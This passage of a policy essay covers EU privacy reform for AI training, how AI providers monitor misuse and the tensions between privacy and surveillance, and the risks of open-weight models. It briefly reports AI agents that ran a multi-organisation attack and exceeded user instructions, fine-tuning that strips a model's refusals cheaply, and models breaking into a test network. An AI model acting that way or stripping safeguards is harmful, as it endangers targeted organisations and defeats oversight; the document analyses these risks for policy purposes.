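The EU's proposed clause on AI and legitimate interest would reduce the risk of disputes like these. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as Article 88c of the GDPR, and the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which negotiates on behalf of the member states, kept it in February 2026. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor also favoured it that month if it came with safeguards, according to a news article circulated by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin.

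Some governments disliked having a privacy rule for one technology. Latvia warned in the Council of the European Union's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that the clause would undermine the principle that the GDPR applies in the same way whatever technology a company uses. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states had turned against the clause by 15 April, but that position held for less than five months.

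On 21 May the presidency circulated a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), which mentioned AI and legitimate interest only in a recital, an explanatory passage accompanying an EU law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that recitals can influence how courts read a law but do not bind like its articles. Industry groups also objected in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), complaining that a recital gave businesses too little certainty and that member states might interpret it differently.

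Ireland took over the presidency in July and restored the clause on 3 September as Article 88 bis, and the Council kept it in the position it adopted on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. The Paypers (2026) lists Germany among the supporters, but Rudl gives more detail, including Germany's wish for an impact assessment first. In any case, Germany was not voting for stricter treatment of AI. According to the privacy group noyb's *KI* (2026), the German government had asked for even wider freedom for AI companies, including limits on people's right to have false information corrected.

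### Whether the clause presumes that AI companies win

noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, claims that under Article 88 bis companies would no longer have to weigh their interests against people's rights in each case. The Paypers relays its view that the law would presume AI companies to have an "overriding" interest.

The wording does not go that far. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes the September draft, under which processing for AI "may be carried out for a legitimate interest" in accordance with Article 6(1)(f). Article 6(1)(f) contains the necessity and balancing tests, so a company that relied on it would still have to pass them. In Rudl's account of the Council's agreed position, Article 6 also remains the legal ground, and people keep a right to object.

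noyb has a better case about how the clause might work in practice. European Law Blog argues that if legislators settle in advance that developing AI is a legitimate aim, this could influence how regulators and courts judge the remaining steps. It considers Article 88 bis an improvement on Article 88c but not a solution. The clause also covers the "operation" of AI as well as its development, so it reaches the prompts that people type and anything they mention about others. And it applies to AI whatever the purpose. In Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*, Schrems complains that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal if a company did it with an AI agent. That is an exaggeration if the balancing test survives, but companies would have a reason to describe ordinary data processing as AI.

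The effect on who builds AI is harder to predict. Critics cited in The Paypers think American companies would benefit most, because most European ones lack the data and capital to compete. A company that has twenty years of users' posts gains more from permission to use them than a company with no users. However, the Council's version covers the interests of a third party as well as those of the company holding the data. European Law Blog explains that this would help a platform that licenses its users' posts to a model developer. A new European developer could buy data that way, but OpenAI could too, and could probably pay more.

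Another part of the package may matter more to frontier developers, because it would remove a legal risk that applies to nearly every large language model. The GDPR specially protects data on matters such as health, religion and sexuality, and legitimate interest alone is not enough to process it. Any large scrape of the web contains some of this data. The Council's May text would allow it to remain in training sets if it was included incidentally and the developer had taken steps to avoid it. The developer would have to erase any it found or, if that would require rebuilding the model, prevent the model from revealing it. Sensitive data in users' prompts would not qualify. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) notes that the October position kept this exemption and added safeguards.

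Developers who need specialised data may benefit most from a change in how regulators define personal data. Hospitals often replace patients' names with codes before sharing records. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that, under draft EDPB guidelines of July 2026, such records could count as anonymous for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The recipient could then train a model on them without needing a legal basis under the GDPR. But if the developer processed the records on the hospital's behalf, the records would remain personal data. The developer's role under the contract could therefore decide whether a medical model gets built.

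None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Rudl expects the Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. According to noyb, as reported by The Paypers, most of the centre-right European People's Party favours looser rules, the centre-left prefers the present ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the changes. EU leaders aim to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the Council of the EU's position. noyb has suggested that the Court of Justice might strike the clause down once it is law.

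### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that access to personal data changes which AI gets built comes from China. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition companies that won government contracts. A company that works for the police may be able to train its software on police surveillance video, and this training can also improve the software it makes for shops or banks.

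Beraja and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the data from the other benefits of a government contract, such as money and prestige. They compared police contracts from places with many surveillance cameras (data-rich contracts) with police contracts from places with few (data-scarce contracts). They counted the software products each company registered before and after winning its contract, and classified each product by its intended customer, government or commercial.

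Places with many cameras may also be richer, so a company might do better there for reasons that have nothing to do with data. The triple-differences design deals with this by using contracts from other parts of government, which bring no surveillance video, as a further comparison. With invented numbers, suppose that companies produce 9 more commercial products after a police contract in places with many cameras, and 5 more in places with few. Suppose that after other government contracts the figures are 3 and 2. The estimated effect of the data is then

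(9 − 5) − (3 − 2) = 3 products.

The first bracket includes any advantage of working in a richer place, and the second removes it if this advantage is the same for both kinds of contract.

Beraja and colleagues found that data-rich contracts led companies to produce substantially more commercial software than data-scarce ones. The companies also wrote more software for storing and handling large amounts of data, which suggests that they had received such data. But registered software is an imperfect measure of innovation, because a count gives equal weight to trivial and important products.

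The study supports the idea that a privacy rule can affect who leads an industry, since a country that kept police video away from companies would presumably have had less of this software. It is much weaker evidence for predictions about AGI. Facial recognition needs millions of faces, which the Chinese state had. But DeepSeek, China's best-known developer of language models, grew out of a hedge fund rather than the surveillance industry, so an advantage in one kind of personal data did not decide who would lead in a more general technology.

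### The GDPR's effect on firms

In Europe, the GDPR did the opposite and made personal data more expensive. Mert Demirer and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), used records from a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies were storing 26% less data than comparable American ones and doing 15% less computation. The GDPR affected them about as much as a 20% rise in the cost of data would have.

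The GDPR also discouraged new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of available apps left the market after the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg report that websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers of technology such as advertising and analytics in the week after the GDPR took effect. They also found that the market became 17% more concentrated, because websites mostly dropped small suppliers and kept Google. The number of suppliers recovered by the end of 2018, so at least part of this effect lasted less than a year.

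These studies describe ordinary companies before the boom in generative AI. An app developer that cannot afford a lawyer may give up, but a frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on compute can hire as many as it needs. *Data-Biased Innovation*, by Carl Benedikt Frey, Giorgio Presidente and Pia Andres, is more directly relevant because it studies AI patents. It found that the GDPR moved European inventors from methods that need a lot of data towards methods that need less, reduced AI patenting in the EU overall, and strengthened established companies. Patents are a poor guide to frontier AI, since developers keep many of their best methods secret. Still, the shift in methods is what one would expect if privacy law influenced the kind of AI that people build.

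### The kind of AI and the date of AGI

Privacy law therefore has its clearest effects on systems that need data about people. It can determine whether a country has a medical model like Foresight or commercial facial recognition trained on police video. It can also help large companies, either because small ones cannot afford to comply or because a looser rule lets the owners of big archives use them. For frontier language models, the available evidence suggests a delay of weeks from its effects on web text, a month's interruption in one country and, at Meta, the loss of one source of data for most of a year.

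Privacy law could still affect how AGI turns out if it helped one company overtake another shortly before AGI was built, but nobody can say which company it would help. Article 88 bis might help Google, which has huge archives, or a European developer that buys data from a newspaper.

Developers could get better evidence now by training two otherwise identical models, one with user conversations and one without, and comparing how well they carry out long work tasks. Some have probably done this already, but they have little reason to publish the results. If the difference were equivalent to several months of progress, the estimate above, which covers only web text, would badly understate what privacy law can do. If the EU adopts Article 88 bis, economists could also compare AI developers in the EU with those in Britain and Switzerland, whose laws would not change at the same time, to see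 whether the EU developers gained ground. They would need to separate medical and other specialised AI, where the effect should be largest, from general-purpose models. If EU developers gained only in specialised AI, that would support the view that privacy law mostly affects the kind of AI people build. If American companies that already had European users gained most, that would support Schrems's complaint about who benefits, even if he misread the text.

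## Privacy, the monitoring of AI use, and state surveillance

Privacy rules affect who can monitor AI users as well as what data developers can train on, because a conversation stored for training may also show that someone is planning an attack. Strict rules might let someone misuse a powerful model unnoticed, while loose rules might give a government or company information that helps it stay in power.

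### How providers detect misuse

Detection usually begins with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes systems that examine what users write and how they use their accounts. These systems include classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as threats and harmless questions. When the software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to colleagues who consider whether to tell the police.

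Staff have to check the conversations that software flags because dangerous users are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million users are planning serious violence, and the software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the people whose conversations staff read would be harmless.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated parts of the attack to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions. To detect this, a provider needs action logs, which record what an agent did, such as the commands it ran, as well as what people typed. These logs can also reveal when an agent exceeds its user's instructions.

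A longer record of a user's requests can help a provider identify attackers. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as any other user to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about 1 in 50,000. After twenty, if each is independent evidence, the odds have doubled twenty times and the chance is about 91%. The true figure would be lower because real requests are not independent. A biologist, for example, may ask twenty related questions for one honest reason. A provider could store a running score instead of the text, but its staff could not then check why a score was high.

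### Retention limits and zero-retention contracts

Many businesses buy AI under a zero data retention contract, under which the provider deletes each prompt and reply after processing them. Banks and hospitals often want this because they have duties of confidentiality. The provider's software can still check each request as it arrives, but it cannot review earlier ones.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, staff could read them only through a controlled process (for example, after an automated flag), and a tamper-proof log would record each access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the change overrode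 zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted the policy would be unpopular and might harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention, a contrast with Anthropic that Axios emphasised in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

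In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would let customers keep the 30 days of logs in their own cloud accounts. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it also promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready. Anthropic released an early version in late November. For some weeks, eligible customers could therefore use Fable without the monitoring that Anthropic had considered necessary in June, though Anthropic still checked requests in real time, according to its *Covered Models*.

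This is some evidence that competition weakens voluntary monitoring. A law binding every provider would remove the pressure to match a rival's looser terms. But the competition also encouraged both companies to design monitoring that exposes less. A law passed in June might have made that design work unnecessary.

### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an 18-year-old Canadian whose conversations involved violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided that the case did not meet its standard, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026). In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

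OpenAI's staff had disagreed about such cases. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which investigators wanted to report far more people than the 15 to 30 a year OpenAI was then referring to police. The legal team argued for more privacy. The company also worried that unannounced police visits would distress young people and their families. OpenAI chose not to report a Texas teenager who had acted out a school shooting with ChatGPT, and its employees know of no violence by him since.

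OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025 and later changed its criteria so that it could report a user who had not named a target, a method and a time. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it would have reported the attacker under the new criteria, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that British Columbia sued the company in September.

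OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If the *Journal*'s figure counts the same thing, the rate has risen at least 27-fold, far more than the number of users could plausibly have grown.

Nobody can tell whether a report in 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Police already knew the attacker from earlier mental health calls. Later cases show that reporting can help but can also do harm. After Claude's safety systems flagged an Israeli man's threats to kill his wife, police seized his legally owned handgun and prosecutors charged him with making threats (Gulf News' *He told AI he wanted to kill his wife. Police came knocking*). His wife said he had threatened her too. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026)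 describes South Korean police searching a man's home for explosives because he had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat. They found nothing, and he said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

Outsiders would need to know how many referrals led police to a real danger to judge whether the threshold is right. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on this in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. In the meantime, companies have a reason to over-report, because failing to report someone who goes on to kill can lead to lawsuits from a whole province, while a needless search mostly harms one person.

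### Identity checks for models and compute

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker from ChatGPT, but she opened a second account. A ban is more effective if the provider knows who each user is. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations that want API access to some of its advanced models to have a representative submit a government ID, which an outside company checks. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to partners it has approved.

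Other proposals would require sellers of computing power to identify their customers, as banks must. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, payment details and purpose of any customer buying enough compute to train a model the bill covered. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to collect the names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses of foreign customers, and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump took office a year later.

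Privacy is a weak objection to checking the buyers of enormous amounts of compute. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. Few customers can spend that much, and their suppliers probably already know who they are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed limiting checks to compute on this scale. The Commerce proposal had no such minimum for its basic identity check, so cloud companies would have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

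The objection is much stronger when the check applies to ordinary users, because it can connect a person's legal name to questions about illness, sex or politics. Identity documents are also valuable to thieves. In 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers had breached an outside supplier and might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents. People without accepted documents would lose access, and a dissident might reasonably avoid a service that knew her name. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 already requires messaging services to verify their users' identities.

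A provider can limit the harm by asking users to prove their identity only when they want an especially dangerous capability, such as help with advanced hacking. The company that checks identities could also tell the provider that a person has passed and is not already banned, without sharing the person's name.

### Data that outlives its purpose

People who worry about surveillance doubt that providers will use logs only for safety. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days (Willison, 2025). The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025, but OpenAI kept much of what it had already saved. The agreement that ended the order did not require it to keep older conversations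 from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

The judge issued the order for a copyright case, not to monitor users, but it showed that a court can override a company's promise to delete data. Governments also ask companies for data directly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other account information. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they give little indication of what a government would demand if it wanted to suppress opposition.

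A government that wanted to monitor its whole population used to need many people. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens, not counting informers. An AI system could read everyone's messages without a large staff, and no clerk could leak a file or refuse an order. The AGI-enforced institutions that MacAskill describes would need this kind of information to identify who was breaking their rules.

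### AI-tocracy

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether local unrest made officials buy more facial recognition technology, and whether buying it reduced later unrest. The study used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog.

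Simply comparing protests with camera purchases could mislead, because officials who expect trouble might buy cameras before any protest happens. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather outside but has little direct effect on what the police buy. If purchases rise after weather that favours protests, the protests are probably the cause. The economists then compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition and places that had bought little.

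Unrest led officials to buy more facial recognition. Where they had bought more of it, weather that normally brings people onto the streets produced less unrest. The companies with contracts also became more innovative, including in products for commercial customers, as the previous section's study of police video would suggest.

The study has limits:

- The count of unrest depends on news reports. If officials who bought facial recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the effect would look larger than it was.
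- Police bought high-resolution cameras too, so facial recognition may not deserve all the credit.
- Fewer local protests do not prove that the national government became more secure, and a study of one authoritarian state cannot show whether the same tools would turn a democracy into one.

This evidence also concerns facial recognition in public places, not conversations with a chatbot. Beraja and colleagues argue that autocracy and innovation reinforce each other when a technology strengthens the ruler and the ruler's demand for it leads to new products for other buyers. Software that scans private conversations could easily meet the first condition, since it might reveal a protest while people were still planning it. It is less clear that it would meet the second, because a government might buy software for finding dissidents without helping anyone build a better general-purpose model.

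Monitoring by a provider can also expose repression. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user connected with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister and to edit reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred a large campaign to suppress dissent from these requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). It would have had much less evidence if it had kept no record of the conversations. But a government that ran its own model would not reveal its plans to a foreign company.

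### Ways to see less

A provider can learn how people use AI without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. It works in four main steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by describing what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model describes each cluster.
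3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users (fewer than 50 conversations, for instance).
4. Another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Staff then see that many people asked for help with, say, tax forms, but not who they were. The system relies on the models to remove everything identifying, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can still be extracted from such summaries. The third step, discarding small clusters, protects a person with a rare illness but limits the system's use for safety, because it would also hide a lone attacker.

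Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, has the same limitation. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of possible answers S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about one person from the answer. With ε = 0.1, including someone's data can make any answer at most about 11% more likely. A provider can achieve this for a count by adding random noise with an average size of 10. This noise barely affects a count of 5,000 users who asked about a certain poison, but it hides whether one user did. Aggregate methods therefore help providers decide which dangers deserve attention, but are nearly useless for catching a particular person.

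Structured transparency is a more general approach, in which an overseer learns only the answer to an agreed question. A dog trained to smell explosives, for example, can reveal that a suitcase contains a bomb without anyone seeing the owner's clothes. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues list its requirements. The overseer must not see the underlying data or be able to infer them from the answer. Both sides must be able to check that the data are genuine and that the software has processed them correctly. Both sides must also agree on who may change the question.

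The new systems for business customers partly follow this design. In Anthropic's system, the customer holds the logs and the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the logs for signs of serious misuse. Metz reports that both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic cannot see the conversations behind it. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, would tell OpenAI only the type and severity of the activity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers who wanted to appeal could choose to share more.

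Both systems still require trust. Customers must trust that the software looks only for what the provider has described, since it has to read the text to scan it. The provider must rely on customers to investigate alerts, which does not help if the customer is the attacker. The provider can cut off access in response to an alert, but may have to do so without knowing whether the alert was correct.

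OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its model answered them. Safety software could run inside the same sealed environment as the model, and the hardware could prove to the customer which program was running, a technique called remote attestation. This would replace some trust in the provider with trust in the chip's maker and in whoever had inspected the program. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Providers must update their detection software as attacks change, but any update could also make it search for something new, such as criticism of a government.

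Ordinary users get less privacy protection than business customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a system for business customers that does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Teenagers and other consumers therefore cannot keep their conversations away from OpenAI's staff the way a bank can.

### Rules for two different fears

Someone who mainly fears misuse expects a small group to use AI for a terrible attack, and wants providers to notice in time. Someone who mainly fears entrenched power expects a government or company to use AI to escape accountability. If each could write the rules alone, they might choose these:

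| Subject | Mainly worried about misuse | Mainly worried about entrenched power |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The provider keeps them for months | The customer keeps them, or the provider deletes them within days |
| Identity checks | Everyone who uses the most capable models | Only buyers of enormous amounts of compute |
| Reports to police | Compulsory, at a low threshold | Only for imminent danger, with published results |
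| Government access | A standing feed of safety alerts | A warrant for each named person |
| Changes to what the software looks for | The provider decides, quickly | An independent body approves them in public |

They could agree on more than the table suggests. Neither has a reason to object to identity checks on the largest buyers of compute, a tamper-proof record of who reads conversations, or a ban on using safety logs for anything other than safety. Customer-held logs might also satisfy both if an outside inspector could investigate alerts that a customer ignored.

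They would still disagree about how much to trust future governments. A monitoring law passed in 2027 would probably outlast the politicians who wrote it, if it lasted as long as the ordinary policies that Freitas-Groff studied. The person who fears entrenched power therefore has a reason to limit what the law lets anyone collect, because a later government could ignore limits on use but could not recover conversations that nobody had stored. The person who fears misuse can reply that a catastrophe in 2028 would be just as permanent. But her rules would do nothing about a model that an attacker ran on his own hardware, because they depend on a provider being able to see what people ask.

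## Whether decisions on open-weight models can be reversed

A company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but once it publishes them it permanently loses the ability to monitor users. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the full model that November. Nobody has managed to make published weights private again. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone posted them on a public forum about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading.

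In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that current governance is not equipped for models that nobody can recall. Legislators can amend a mistaken privacy clause or compute threshold, but they cannot retrieve model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open weights therefore look like the clearest case of path dependence in AI policy.

### Which safeguards survive publication

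Most of the protection around a closed model, such as monitoring and bans, is outside the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that control over access is needed to apply these measures, and to strengthen a model's safeguards or withdraw it after release.

A model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can alter it with further training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. Attackers may not need to remove the refusals at all. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.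 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software.

A safeguard is more durable if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

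Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has tried something similar for hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without filtering, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these scores. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

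Users of a published model can often still be supervised. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fill the memory of more than 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most organisations will therefore use a copy hosted by a cloud company, which can monitor and ban its customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours relying on cloud companies rather than on export controls. But a hostile government or a rich criminal group could run the model privately, and smaller models will eventually be as capable.

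### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so four months is a rough estimate.

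In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

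AISI and Epoch AI report different trends. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so the hacking gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Both could be right, since open-weight developers may have concentrated on programming. CAISI's results fit this explanation, because it found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from February 2026 on hacking but to one from December 2025 overall.

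An average lag can also hide sudden jumps at the frontier. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In July AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

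Chinese companies lead among open developers. In Epoch AI's data from May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open model from August 2025, scored 140.8.

### How long defenders have

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking ability in January. Defenders have until May to find and fix the weaknesses it can exploit if open models trail by four months, and until August if they trail by seven. A hospital that gets access to the closed model only in March has two months less in either case.

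Suppose the United States forbids its companies to publish such a model. Let a be the lag, in months, of the best open developer under American law, and b the lag of the best one elsewhere. The first open model with this ability arrives after min(a, b) months without the ban and after b months with it.

| Lag of best US open developer (a) | Lag of best foreign open developer (b) | Arrival without the ban | Arrival with the ban |
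|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 4 months | May | May |
| 4 months | 4 months | May | May |
| 2 months | 4 months | March | May |
| 4 months | 10 months | May | November |

The first row is closest to the situation in 2026. A ban would start to matter only if American open developers overtook the Chinese ones.

American policy could still affect b indirectly. Some developers train models on the answers of better ones, a technique called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion is unproven. If it is correct, restricting access to closed models would lengthen the lag. Tighter controls on chips might also lengthen it.

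On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer Astra model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. The test may have been easier than attacking a real target, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

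### What a release adds

A release does little harm if attackers can already do everything it enables. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, after allowing for existing defences. They found that research at the time was insufficient to estimate this risk.

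OpenAI applied a test like this before it published gpt-oss in 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, since an attacker could do the same. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, but it might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did.

How much risk an open release adds depends on which existing models it is compared with. Suppose hacking ability runs from 0 to 100. The best open model scores 40, the best closed model, which has strong safeguards, scores 80, and a developer wants to publish a model that scores 75. The new model is 5 points below the frontier but 35 points above anything an attacker can run without supervision. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models,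 the rule would allow this release. If attackers can easily get around the closed model's safeguards, the 35-point gap overstates the added risk.

Marginal risk also changes as models improve. When no model is much help to an attacker, publishing one adds almost no risk. The first open model that gives serious help adds much more. Later models of similar ability add little, because the first one is already available.

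This creates two problems for a regulator that judges each release separately. If it allows any release that adds no more than 5 points, ten releases that add 4 points each will raise the level by 40. If two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that its release makes no difference as long as the other goes ahead. A regulator could avoid the first problem by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of 2025. But it would then block models that added nothing to what was already available, which would hurt honest users without hindering attackers.

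### The costs of keeping models closed

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A company that was using Fable to look for weaknesses in its own software lost access to the model overnight. A company running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines could not have been cut off in this way.

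Open models are also cheaper. AISI paid roughly $85 to run Anthropic's Opus 4.5 through one long simulated attack, but estimates that using DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19 at advertised prices. The lower price helps criminals as much as it helps a small hospital's security team. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. A closed developer can give outside researchers this access privately, but it can also refuse researchers who might embarrass it.

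Supporters of openness worry most about concentrated power. If a few companies, or the government that supervises them, control the only advanced models, everyone else needs their permission to use one. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, so they will build on open ones.

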